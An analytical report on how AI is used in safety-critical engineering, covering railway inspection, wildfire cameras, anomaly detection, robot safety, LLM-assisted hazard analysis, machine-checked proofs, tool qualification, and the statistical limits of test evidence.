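| Geometry measurement | Monthly | At least monthly |
| Deadline for dealing with a geometry defect | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Deadline for the more serious ones | 48 hours | Immediately |
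| If defects exceed the limits | Two months' grace | Normal inspections from the next week |

The limits per 100 miles tested are 2 geometry defects and 0.1 of the more serious kind. A qualified person has to review the readings, and someone has to verify each defect on the ground. The Federal Railroad Administration also forbids railroads to make their results look better by imposing a temporary speed limit before a measurement run and lifting it afterwards without repairing anything.

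The main weakness of these conditions is that the limits cover only geometry. If inspectors missed more broken fasteners after their visits were halved, both figures could remain unchanged. Railroads must report every derailment on the routes concerned, but derailments are rare, and the reports come after the harm has happened. A better measure would be how long non-geometry defects remain in the track before someone finds them.

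The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) describes the arrangement as expanded field testing. According to BMWED, Union Pacific and BNSF began reducing inspections in spring 2026, CSX gave notice that it would join in July, and the three together would bring nearly a third of the largest railroads' track miles under the new terms.

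In the first month on BNSF's southern routes, inspectors found 2,560 defects and automated systems found 157. The union cites these figures as evidence against cancelling visual inspections. They show that visual inspection still finds most defects, but they don't show how many defects the cancelled inspections would have found, or how much sooner.

Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports four derailments in one year near Altoona, Pennsylvania, two of them after Norfolk Southern received permission to inspect less. The company says it has not reduced visual inspections in that region. If so, reduced inspections cannot have caused the derailments. Some members of Congress want to ban such reductions altogether. *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* proposed a legal requirement for two visual inspections a week on main lines of Class 3 and above.

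### The arithmetic of rare defects

Track defects, like emergencies on the road, are rare, so even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a learned model checks pictures of 100,000 track segments, of which 100 are defective. It detects 95 percent of the defective segments and wrongly flags 1 percent of the sound ones:

- true alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- false alarms: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999
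- share of alarms that are real: 95 ÷ (95 + 999) = 8.7 percent

About 9 percent of the alarms are real, because sound segments outnumber defective ones by 999 to 1. If only 10 segments were defective, less than 1 percent of the same model's alarms would be real.

The model can still be well worth having. An inspector would find a defect in one of every 1,000 segments without it, but in about one of every 12 segments it flags. If someone can judge each flagged picture on a screen in ten seconds, checking them all takes about three hours. But if every alarm means stopping trains or digging up a street, 999 false alarms might cost more than the defects would.

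A second test can remove most of the false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the model's. With the same error rates, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 true alarms and only about 10 of the 999 false ones. About 90 percent of the remaining alarms would then be real, but the two checks together would miss about 10 defects instead of 5. Two cameras looking through the same fog would not give this benefit, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

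The defects the model misses matter most when it replaces another inspection, because it then has to find at least as many dangerous defects as the inspectors did, and find them as early. If the railway keeps its inspectors working as before, every defect that only the model finds is a gain.

### Wildfire cameras

Wildfire detection has gone further than track inspection in making learned models part of daily work. ALERTCalifornia, a camera network run by the University of California San Diego, had 1,211 cameras by September 2025. Each turns a full circle every two minutes and takes 12 photographs, according to Government Technology's *AI Cameras Are Spotting California Wildfires Before Humans Call 911*. That is 720 circles a day:

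12 × 720 × 1,211 = about 10.5 million photographs a day.

A smoke-detection model that wrongly flagged 1 percent of about 10.5 million photographs a day would produce about 105,000 false alarms daily. A usable system has to be far more selective, for example by waiting until smoke appears in several successive photographs. Dispatch staff then verify each alert before sending anyone. The software has still mistaken dust and clouds for smoke, and its developers had to train it to ignore steam from a geothermal field.

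Choosing the alarm threshold is difficult because the earliest smoke is the faintest. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) set two small learned detectors to catch 95 percent of all images containing fire or smoke. Both caught more than 99 percent of the images with fire and smoke together, but only 91 to 92 percent of those with smoke alone. The overall target hid this weakness on the images that matter most for early warning. The strongest false alarms included a forest in fog, clouds over mountains and a bedroom lamp.

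General-purpose AI models cannot yet easily replace purpose-built detectors. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 112 camera frames with smoke and 112 without. The models detected smoke in 51 to 64 percent of the frames that contained it. With a reference image from the same camera sequence, they detected it in 55 to 74 percent, but four of the models also raised more false alarms, on up to 6 percent of the smoke-free frames.

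California's state fire agency, CAL FIRE, has used the cameras' alerts since 2023. In the first two months, at six of its 21 command centres, the system correctly identified 77 fires before anyone called 911, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can AI fight wildfires?* (2023). According to CAL FIRE's figures, there were 7,553 fires in its area in 2024, and the cameras detected 1,668 of them, or 22 percent. They detected 636 before any 911 call, or 38 percent of the camera detections and about 8 percent of all the fires.

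Later figures are higher and harder to compare. Axios' *How AI helps spot wildfires before 911 calls* (2026) reports that officials first learned of more than 900 Californian fires in 2025 through the Alert West camera platform. Security Today (2026), citing CAL FIRE, reports that ALERTCalifornia detected about 3,600 incidents over 12 months, more than half of them before 911 calls. That would be at least 1,800, about twice the Axios figure. The two counts may cover different periods and kinds of incident, so they are poor evidence of a trend.

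Camera locations account for part of the gap between fires and detections. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026), which argues for drones, examined 817 Californian ignitions from 2024. Just under half were within 10 km of a camera, and 93 percent were within 32 km. These percentages are upper limits on the share of fires that cameras could detect at those ranges, because a camera doesn't detect every fire within range. For example, a ridge can hide a fire at the bottom of a canyon until the smoke has risen well above it.

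AI wildfire cameras are most useful where few people live. Pineda and Peterson (2026), in *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI*, report that Arizona's largest electric utility receives camera alerts about 45 minutes before the first 911 call on average. This is the utility's own figure, and the average excludes any fires the cameras missed. In towns, residents often report a fire within minutes. Faster detection also does little against a fire driven by hurricane-force wind.

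None of these figures measures how much less land burned. That would require a comparison with similar fires in places without cameras. Some individual cases are encouraging, such as a fire near Auburn that a camera detected at 2:33 a.m. and crews put out before it spread beyond an area 30 feet square. Pano AI, which supplies cameras and round-the-clock monitoring, charges around $50,000 per camera a year. That could be worth the price in a remote forest beside a power line but not in a suburb.

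Utilities also use image analysis to prevent fires. Overstory, a company whose customers include the Californian utility PG&E, uses satellite images to find trees that threaten power lines. PG&E told Scientific American that its number of ignitions suspected to involve vegetation fell by nearly 50 percent between 2024 and 2025. The comparison covers only two years, and differences in weather or in PG&E's other fire precautions could explain part of the fall.

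### Leaks, bridges and worn machinery

Many failures show up in sensor readings before anyone can see them. Developers often have few recordings of real failures, so they can't always train a model on labelled examples. Instead, they can train it on normal operation and have it flag readings that don't fit. This is called anomaly detection, and the National Academies list it among the uses of unsupervised learning (learning without labels).

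Pipeline operators have long detected leaks without machine learning, by comparing the flow into a pipe with the flow out, but measurement error can hide small leaks. Suppose 1,000 cubic metres an hour enter a pipe and the meter at each end may be wrong by 0.5 percent. The two readings can then differ by 10 cubic metres an hour without a leak. If operators set the alarm above that level to avoid false alarms, they can miss a leak of 8 cubic metres an hour, or 192 a day.

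A learned model can predict how a pipeline's readings normally vary when pumps start or the temperature changes, which allows a tighter alarm limit. On water mains, a model can also pick out likely leaks in recordings from microphones attached to the pipes, since escaping water makes a steady noise. Traffic and pumps make noise too, so a crew normally confirms the position of a leak before digging. If a pipeline's pressure becomes dangerous, a conventional pressure switch or relief valve can still act independently of the model.

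Damage can change the frequencies at which a bridge vibrates, but so can a cold night or heavy traffic. A model trained on a year of readings can predict the usual frequency for the conditions and flag departures from it. Dam engineers can do the same with seepage and movement, which vary with the water level. Testing these systems is harder. Years of ordinary operation show how often they raise false alarms, but hardly any of these structures fail, so engineers know much less about how often the systems would miss real damage. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak grounds for skipping an inspection.

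Predictive maintenance applies the same methods to machines that wear out. A worn bearing vibrates differently from a new one, and a model can use the change to estimate when the bearing will need replacing. Factories and railways replace many such parts, so developers have more failures to learn from than they do with bridges.

New York's subway operator ran a pilot in which engineers mounted Google Pixel phones on subway cars to record sound and vibration (MTA, 2025). A machine-learning model used the recordings to pick out places where the track might be defective. Inspectors then walked to those places, and their reports provided more training data. Google says the system identified 92 percent of the defect locations that inspectors had found.

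That is a promising result from the company that built the system, but the announcement gives no false-alarm rate, and a system that flagged every metre of track would have scored 100 percent. Because the inspectors' findings were the standard, the 92 percent figure also excludes any defects that the system found and the inspectors missed. The MTA mostly presents the benefit as fewer delays and cheaper repairs, with safety as a further gain.

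Predictive maintenance can reduce risk even if it never acts as a safety function. If engineers replace a failing pump before it causes a dangerous rise in pressure, the plant's emergency shutdown has to act less often. But if the company uses the same predictions to service its pumps less often, a missed warning may lead to a breakdown that the old maintenance schedule would have prevented.

### Forecasting electricity demand

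Electricity companies have used neural networks to forecast demand since the 1990s. The networks learn from past demand how it depends on temperature, time of day and day of the week. Grid operators use the forecast to decide which power stations to run, often with optimisation software whose results engineers can check against written limits.

Grid operators expect the forecast to be wrong and keep spare capacity ready. If the forecast is 40,000 megawatts and demand turns out 2 percent higher, the grid needs another 800 megawatts. With 1,500 megawatts in reserve, operators can cover the error at extra cost without anyone losing power. If a line fails, conventional protective relays disconnect it within a fraction of a second, regardless of the forecast.

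Load forecasting is one of the easier uses to justify because the operator learns the size of every error within a day and can set the reserve accordingly. But a long run of small errors can give false confidence if a heatwave or a cluster of new data centres pushes demand outside the range of the training data.

### Stopping industrial robots

Safety systems around robots have to act before a person could review an alarm. Factories have traditionally used fences, light curtains and laser scanners. A light curtain stops the robot when anything interrupts its beams, and a scanner stops it when anything enters a marked zone, so neither has to distinguish people from objects.

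The zone must be large enough for the robot to stop before someone reaches it. If detecting a person and stopping the robot takes half a second in total, someone walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the zone has to extend at least that far beyond the robot's reach, plus a margin for outstretched arms. If a camera system needs another 0.3 seconds to process its images, the zone has to extend nearly half a metre further.

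Cameras can provide this protection without machine learning, because a depth camera can check whether a space is empty and stop the robot if it is not. A learned model can also distinguish a worker from a trolley or pallet, so the robot can keep running when only a pallet comes close. This reduces unnecessary stops and gives staff less reason to bypass the protection.

Using a learned model to detect workers near a robot adds a new way to fail, because the model can miss someone. If workers enter the zone 20 times a shift and the model misses one entry in 10,000, it will fail to stop the robot about once every 500 shifts. A factory can avoid depending on the miss rate by using the model to slow the robot early and a conventional scanner to make the final stop. Relying on the model alone to protect workers from a moving robot is much harder to justify, and machinery rules require strong evidence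 for it.

### What nuclear operators use AI for

Nuclear operators have been cautious about where they use generative AI. PG&E has installed a generative AI system at its Diablo Canyon plant in California that searches documents but does not control the reactors. World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* describes it as reportedly the first of its kind on site at a US nuclear plant. The plant has to keep a vast technical archive to satisfy regulators, and the system should cut searches from hours to seconds, according to the American Nuclear Society's *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon*.

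A search tool can still affect safety if an engineer relies on an outdated procedure it retrieved. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) quotes Dawn Addis, the area's state legislator, as having "many unanswered questions" about safety, oversight and jobs. One expert in the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) expects people to keep operating the reactors and says the industry will not let AI "take control" of them.

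### Who makes the final decision

In most of these uses, AI advises, and a person or a conventional device makes the final decision. Dispatchers verify smoke before sending fire engines, and inspectors walk to the places a model flags. Relief valves, protective relays and laser scanners work whether or not the AI detects anything. The main exception in wide use is automatic braking in cars, where a learned model can trigger the brakes directly.

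Organisations can come to rely more on AI without giving it control, if they cut back the older checks it was meant to support. California had more than 600 fire lookout towers in the mid-20th century. It now has 217, of which about 50 have regular staff, mostly volunteers. Mobile phones and aircraft account for much of that decline, but AI camera systems have taken over part of the lookouts' work. On a remote hillside at night, there may be nobody to report a fire that the software misses.

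In *Load-Bearing*, a study of AI in American infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to displace human labour gradually and leave people fewer opportunities to intervene. This can happen on railways even with conventional sensors. A broken fastener that no machine detects may go unnoticed for three or four days if inspectors visit twice a week, and for seven days if they visit once.

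## Can AI help find hazards and design safer products?

Engineers also use AI before a product is built, to suggest what could go wrong, search for better shapes and write software. Hazards are cheapest to deal with at this stage because engineers may still be able to change the design to remove them. In experiments, language models (AI systems that generate text) quickly produce long lists of hazards, but many entries are wrong, and the models are poor at judging which hazards matter most. AI is easier to trust where a separate check can confirm each answer, as with computer-checked proofs about software.

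### Three ways to look for hazards

An electric kettle is simple enough to show how the main methods differ. It has a heating element, a steam switch that turns the element off when the water boils, and a cut-out that turns the element off if it overheats.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), according to the UK Ministry of Defence, a team from several disciplines questions every part of a process to find ways it could deviate from the design. Chemical companies adopted the method widely after the Flixborough disaster, which killed 28 people. The team combines guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" with properties such as flow and temperature. For the kettle, "less water" means it may boil dry and overheat, and "more water" means it may spit from the spout. A language model receives a description or diagram and fills in a worksheet of causes, consequences and safeguards.

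Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the ways each part of a product could fail. In a kettle, for example, the contacts in the steam switch could weld together, leaving only the cut-out to stop the kettle boiling. Analysts score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the scores, as Collier, Gruss and Abrahams explain in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment*. If the welded contacts score 6, 4 and 5, the result is 120. A rare fault that makes the metal body live might score 10, 2 and 4, which gives 80. The more dangerous fault ranks lower, so the number can't replace judgement. An AI model may be asked to propose the failures, the scores or both.

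System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses to avoid, such as a burn or a fire, then identifies who or what controls the equipment. For each control action, analysts ask whether harm could follow if it is missing, happens at the wrong moment, lasts too long or stops too soon. Suppose someone empties the kettle and puts it back on its base with the switch still on. The element then heats without water, which an FMEA could overlook because no part has failed. In an STPA, the model lists such unsafe actions and drafts rules to prevent them, such as "the element must not heat without water".

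### What models find, miss and invent

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention*, gave four models the same diagram of pipes and instruments and compared the resulting worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86 percent on a measure of similarity to the experts' text, but only 19 to 37 percent of their scenarios were valid, because a scenario can use the right terms and still get the physics wrong. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. At those rates, an engineer would have to identify the 7 to 13 valid ones.

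The models in that study also suggested mostly procedures as safeguards, and procedures rank near the bottom of the order of preference. The study used models of the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones may do better. In a week-long trial of a tool called HAZOP.AI, accuracy improved greatly as its developers refined the prompts, but the tool kept listing failures that could not happen, according to The Chemical Engineer's *AI’s Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room*.

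Models do much better when the answer is largely in a document. *From Documents to Database* (2025) had a model list the places where 12 types of industrial equipment can fail, and compared the lists with experts' FMEAs. When the model had the whole reference document, 99 percent of its entries were correct and it found 84 percent of the experts' entries. Naming the parts that can fail is also easier than working out what happens when they fail.

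*AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, describes work in which ChatGPT identified failures that human analysts had missed. But product-safety professionals who rated an early version of ChatGPT for Collier and colleagues found its guidance generic and occasionally outlandish, although it was good at brainstorming about products such as window blinds and bath toys.

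How well language models perform STPA depends on how much of the work engineers do. In an early study of automatic emergency braking, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found ChatGPT too unreliable to use alone, but thought that with a carefully designed process it might outperform human experts. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) also found weaknesses when ChatGPT and Gemini were used alone. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report high accuracy on individual steps within a software tool for engineers that they built themselves.

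The largest of these experiments concerns deciding how serious a hazard is once it has been found. Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate how often a car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, how severe that harm could be, and whether the driver could still prevent it. A fixed table converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), the car industry's counterpart to the SIL. The levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management.

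*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 3,000 cases collected from real car projects, all about a car that drives or accelerates when it should not. Most of the models were nearly perfect at naming the people at risk, but the best score for describing the chain of events was only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues call the models' hazard descriptions plausible, which seems too favorable given that score.

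The models were also poor at assigning the levels. The best score was 0.26 out of 1, on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. The models wrongly assigned no level to 15 percent of the cases that needed an ASIL, and this rose to 41 percent when they were asked to write out their reasoning. An engineer who accepted such a rating would drop the special safety requirements for that hazard.

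Two human reviewers agreed on about 90 percent of the ratings in the same data. They were checking ratings that other engineers had already made, which makes agreement easier, but the gap is still large. The test covers only one kind of malfunction, and the strongest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.5, so it doesn't show what newer models can do.

Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* recommends splitting hazard identification into steps and having an engineer check each one. A single "list hazards" prompt tends to produce inconsistently structured output, and a reviewer can't easily tell where an entry came from.

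### What a finished analysis cannot show

Rob Alexander, a senior lecturer at the University of York, argues in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (2026) that hazard analysis is valuable because engineers discover things about their system that they did not know. His objection to using AI for this work would therefore apply even if the models were more accurate. The lists and diagrams are by-products, and some of the results, such as the overall accident probability calculated from a chain of possible failures, are of doubtful validity anyway. Nobody can tell from the finished document how much the engineers learned. Alexander accepts that AI may help, but advises "great caution".

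Suppose an engineer works through "less water" for the kettle and realises that the steam switch and the cut-out open the same pair of contacts. If those contacts weld together, both protections fail at once. A year later, when a supplier offers cheaper contacts, the engineer knows why using them would be dangerous. A colleague who only approved the same line in an AI's worksheet may not remember the risk.

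This is a good argument about the people who will make later decisions, but it is weaker for individual findings. If a model identifies the risk that a child could pull the kettle down by its cord, and the manufacturer shortens the cord, fewer children get burned regardless of where the idea came from.

People who favour using AI reply that models widen coverage and free experts' time for harder problems. Evidence from a neighbouring field supports the first claim. In *Will AI also replace inspectors* (2025), human inspectors looking for usability defects in software found 57 percent of them and Gemini found 43 percent. Together they found 84 percent. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have found about 75 percent:

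1 − (0.433 × 0.567) = 0.754.

The people and the model were therefore unusually good at finding different defects. But studies like this can exaggerate the share of defects found if their list of defects comes from what the participants found, because the list omits any defect that everyone missed. Safety engineers could avoid this by using an older product whose accidents are now known. They could randomly assign teams to work alone, to start from an AI draft, or to consult the AI only after finishing their own analysis, and then count how many of the real hazards each team found. The study would need a model with no information about the accidents.

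To test the claim about time, researchers would instead have to record how many hours the AI saves and whether engineers spend them on difficult hazards or managers shorten the schedule. They could test Alexander's argument by giving each team an unexpected fault or design change after the analysis and seeing which team best predicts the effects. This would measure insight without relying on the document.

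In *The Competence Shadow* (2026), Siddique predicts that the order in which an engineer and an AI work affects how many hazards they find. Engineers who start from an AI's list tend to think within its categories, spend most of their time checking its entries, and doubt hazards it left out. In his model, an engineer alone finds 85 percent of hazards and an AI alone finds 65 percent. Together they find 68 percent if the engineer reviews the AI's list, and 90 percent if the engineer works first and the AI then looks for gaps.

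These percentages depend on values that Siddique chose for illustration and that nobody has measured in safety work. With no loss of attention, the first arrangement would find about 95 percent. Still, having engineers work first and consult the AI afterwards takes little extra effort and keeps their own reasoning intact, so it is a sensible default until someone runs the experiment.

There is less evidence on models that draft safety cases. They are attractive because a safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025). That study had four models review safety cases rather than draft them, and concluded that a person must stay involved. A model drafting a case might also support a claim about the current version of a kettle with a test report on last year's, and the paragraph would read as well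 as a correct one. To measure how often reviewers miss such errors, researchers could plant gaps in AI-drafted and human-drafted cases and compare how many reviewers catch.

### When one model checks another

A cheaper way to catch mistakes is to have a second model review the first one's work. This helps only as far as the two models make different mistakes. Suppose a model misses 20 percent of hazards and the second model also misses 20 percent. If their misses are unrelated, 4 percent of hazards escape both:

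0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04.

If the second model misses 70 percent of the hazards that the first one missed, 14 percent escape:

0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14.

The second check then removes less than a third of the misses instead of four-fifths. This is the same problem as a common-cause failure in two layers of protection. Language models are prone to it because developers train them on much the same text and in similar ways.

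*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on standard tests and found that pairs often gave the same answer when both were wrong. The tendency was stronger among more accurate models. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Buying two models from different suppliers therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

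Voting among many models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. For 98 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84 percent, below the best single model's 91 percent. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) shows mathematically that, among outside sources with the same error rate, the most misleading for a model is one whose errors match the model's own.

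These studies used questions with known answers, but hazard analysis is more open-ended, so the percentages don't apply to it directly. The shared gaps could be worse there, because neither model is given a list of options that includes what it left out. A second model can still catch slips such as a wrong unit or a missing row. To find hazards that all the models miss, engineers need a different kind of check, such as a physical test, accident records or someone who has repaired the product.

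### Learned simulation and generative design

AI can also help with the design itself. To predict how a car's battery pack will behave in a crash, engineers divide a computer model of it into many small pieces and calculate the forces on each piece over thousands of tiny time steps. One run can take hours. Engineers can train a neural network on the results of earlier runs to predict the outcome almost instantly from details such as the thickness of the walls or the position of a beam. They can then compare thousands of designs instead of a few dozen, and may find a stronger one they would never have tried.

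Such a network repeats any mistake in the simulations it learned from, such as a wrong value for the strength of a weld. It is also unreliable for designs unlike the ones it learned from. Crash behaviour can change suddenly. For example, a slightly thinner beam may buckle instead of bending, but a network trained on beams that bent may predict only a slightly worse result.

Searching for the best design makes these errors more dangerous. Suppose a crash must not push the casing in by more than 6 millimetres, but would push it in by 10 in all 1,000 designs an engineer is considering. The network's predictions are right on average, but each is typically 2 millimetres too high or too low. By chance, about 23 designs will appear to pass, and the best will have a prediction of about 3.5 millimetres. The search therefore selects the designs for which the network most underestimates the damage.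 A full simulation of the winning design would normally expose the error, and a physical crash test can then check the simulation.

In generative design, engineers specify the loads, fixed points, material and limits, and software proposes the shape. Much of this software optimises the shape by removing material wherever the calculated stress is low. Some newer tools use models trained on earlier designs. With either kind, the most serious mistake may be in the engineers' specification.

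Suppose designers ask for the lightest kettle handle that can lift two litres of water. The software will remove any material that lifting does not require, including material that would have helped the handle survive a knock against the tap. An older, heavier handle might have survived the knock even if nobody had planned for it. Hazard analysis is therefore more important when software designs the part, because the part is less likely to withstand a hazard that nobody listed.

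The same methods can make products safer if engineers give them the right goal. Software could search for a kettle shape that is harder to tip over but holds as much water. That would reduce the hazard itself, though engineers would have to justify the design like any other.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves out

Many products now contain software, and AI has made it much easier to prove properties of software. A formal proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs someone tried. A proof checker, which is a conventional program, verifies each step and rejects the proof if the AI has made a mistake in it.

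In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Its model Claude wrote the proofs in a project with Theorem, a formal verification company, and found bugs that people had missed for years. Such proofs used to take years of expert effort. The title of Smith (2026) gives the scale: *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*.

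The libraries belong to a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Claude turned 239 of the project's test programs into proofs that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program finishes without crashing or misusing memory, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For those programs, the proofs rule out a class of systematic failure that testing can never fully exclude.

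The proofs do not cover larger inputs or other ways of using the libraries, and they assume that the processor and operating system match their mathematical models. A program that never crashes can still give the wrong answer. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that now that AI can write proofs, the hard part is stating what the software should do and modelling its surroundings. They work for a company that sells verification, but the kettle example supports their argument.

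Suppose an AI proves that a kettle's controller always switches off the element when the water reaches 100°C. At 3,000 metres above sea level, water boils at about 90°C. The water never reaches 100°C, so the element stays on and the kettle boils dry. The proof is correct, but the engineers specified the wrong condition. A HAZOP team might have caught this by considering "less pressure".

A program can be "verified" without any proof that it produces the right result. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs with proofs, following another team's method. On one standard set of problems, the checker accepted 99.1 percent of the results. About 95 percent of those did not state what result the program should produce, so the checker had confirmed little more than that the program would run and finish properly. Only 1.9 percent had a proof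 tied to a separately named requirement.

The method's instructions did not ask for such requirements, so these figures do not mean that nearly all the programs were wrong. But stating the requirements does not solve the whole problem. Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that ties every proof to a named requirement, and 11 to 15 percent of its verified programs still failed tests the system had not been given.

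### Qualifying the tools

Engineers had to deal with untrustworthy tools long before AI. For example, a faulty compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) can introduce a defect even when the source code is correct. Safety standards therefore require evidence about the tools as well as the product. IEC 61508 divides software tools into three classes by the harm their errors can do.

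| Class | Effect of an error in the tool | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Cannot affect the final software | Text editor |
| T2 | May leave a defect undetected | Testing tool |
| T3 | May put a defect into the software | Compiler |

Developers have to assess how much they rely on T2 and T3 tools and how those tools could fail. For T3 tools, they also need evidence that the tool meets its specification, or some other way to control its errors.

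The classes fit some uses of AI badly. A model that writes a controller's code clearly belongs in T3. A model that lists hazards produces no code, so a literal reading might put it in T1 alongside text editors, even though a hazard it misses could remain in every kettle sold.

ISO 26262 handles this case better. It requires the manufacturer to assess whether an error in the tool could introduce a fault into the product or hide one, and how likely later steps are to catch the error. If they are very likely to catch it, the tool needs no qualification. Otherwise, the manufacturer may have to test the tool, examine how its maker developed it, or show a good record of use.

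That makes the later check decisive, and some checks are much stronger than others. A proof checker catches an invalid proof whoever wrote it, so developers need to qualify the checker, not the AI. Similarly, a full simulation can check a design that a neural network suggested. A reviewer who reads a list of hazards can strike out the wrong entries but may never think of the missing ones. Siddique points out that current rules do not count a plausible but incomplete list as a malfunction. He proposes that companies qualify the whole process, including who analyses the product first, and not just the tool.

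Frequent updates also make AI tools harder to qualify. Qualification applies to a particular version of a tool used in a particular way. Developers may keep the same compiler for years, but the supplier of an online AI model may change it within months. A manufacturer that relies on such a model needs a fixed version, or has to repeat its tests after every update.

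## Why is a good test record not enough?

A test without failures shows that failures are probably rarer than some limit, which depends on the length of the test. In AAA's track tests, the Toyota Camry avoided the dummy in all five night runs with ordinary clothes. A car that hits the dummy in 45 percent of such runs would still complete five without a collision about one time in 20. Testers may have to run a system for thousands of years to demonstrate the failure rates that industrial safety functions need. If the system has a learned component, the conditions or the software will almost certainly change long before then.

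### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p run enough trials that a system with that rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

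The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. The number of failure-free trials is therefore about

n = 3 ÷ p.

| Claimed failure rate | Corresponding level | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 demands | Strict end of SIL 2 | 3,000 demands |
| 1 in 10 million hours | Strict end of SIL 2, continuous use | 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years |
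| 1 in 1 billion hours | Strict end of SIL 4 | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

A single failure raises the number of test demands required from 3 ÷ p to about 4.7 ÷ p, or from 3,000 to about 4,700. If engineers fix the fault that caused the failure, they have a new version of the system, and strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the 95 percent means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing. It does not mean that a system that passes is 95 percent likely to be good enough. If manufacturers submit 1,000 designs, of which 10 are nearly perfect and 990 are slightly worse than the limit, about 50 of the bad designs will pass by luck, along with the 10 good ones. Five out of six designs that pass will then be bad.

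### What the rule assumes

The rule also depends on how testers choose and judge the trials. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) list the conditions in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Testers have to draw trials at random from the situations the system will meet in use, in the right proportions, and reproduce those situations accurately. Three thousand successful stops on a sunny test track, for example, would be weak evidence about stopping on rainy nights. Testers also need a reliable way to tell success from failure, and grounds for thinking that the future will resemble the past. Bloomfield and Rushby call meeting these conditions "very demanding", even for a claim of one failure in 1,000.

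It can be hard to tell success from failure. If a car brakes and there is no collision, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Engineers then have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on how they assume other road users would have behaved.

Trials are seldom fully independent of one another, because a car may spend hours on the same quiet motorway. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated that when assessors allow for some doubt about independence, their confidence in the system rises at first as the failure-free record grows, but eventually falls towards zero. This is because a very long run of successes starts to look like a long stretch of easy conditions, which could occur even if the system's overall failure rate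 were too high.

### The 1993 results

Two papers from 1993 showed how far testing falls short for the most critical software. The first, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considered a computer that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter than the last row of the table. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

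They also examined a possible shortcut of fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability fell from 98 percent per input to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The remaining bugs are the hardest to find because they rarely cause a failure.

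Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, looked at a wider range of evidence, including backup systems and good engineering practice. They concluded that even all of it combined would often fall short by several factors of ten. Authorities could then refuse the system, accept it with limited confidence, or openly set a less demanding target for its first years. The last option is a political decision about acceptable risk, and Littlewood and Strigini thought people should treat it as one.

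The reliability that testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, and neither paper sets one limit for all software. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini rejected the common reading that nobody can demonstrate better than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

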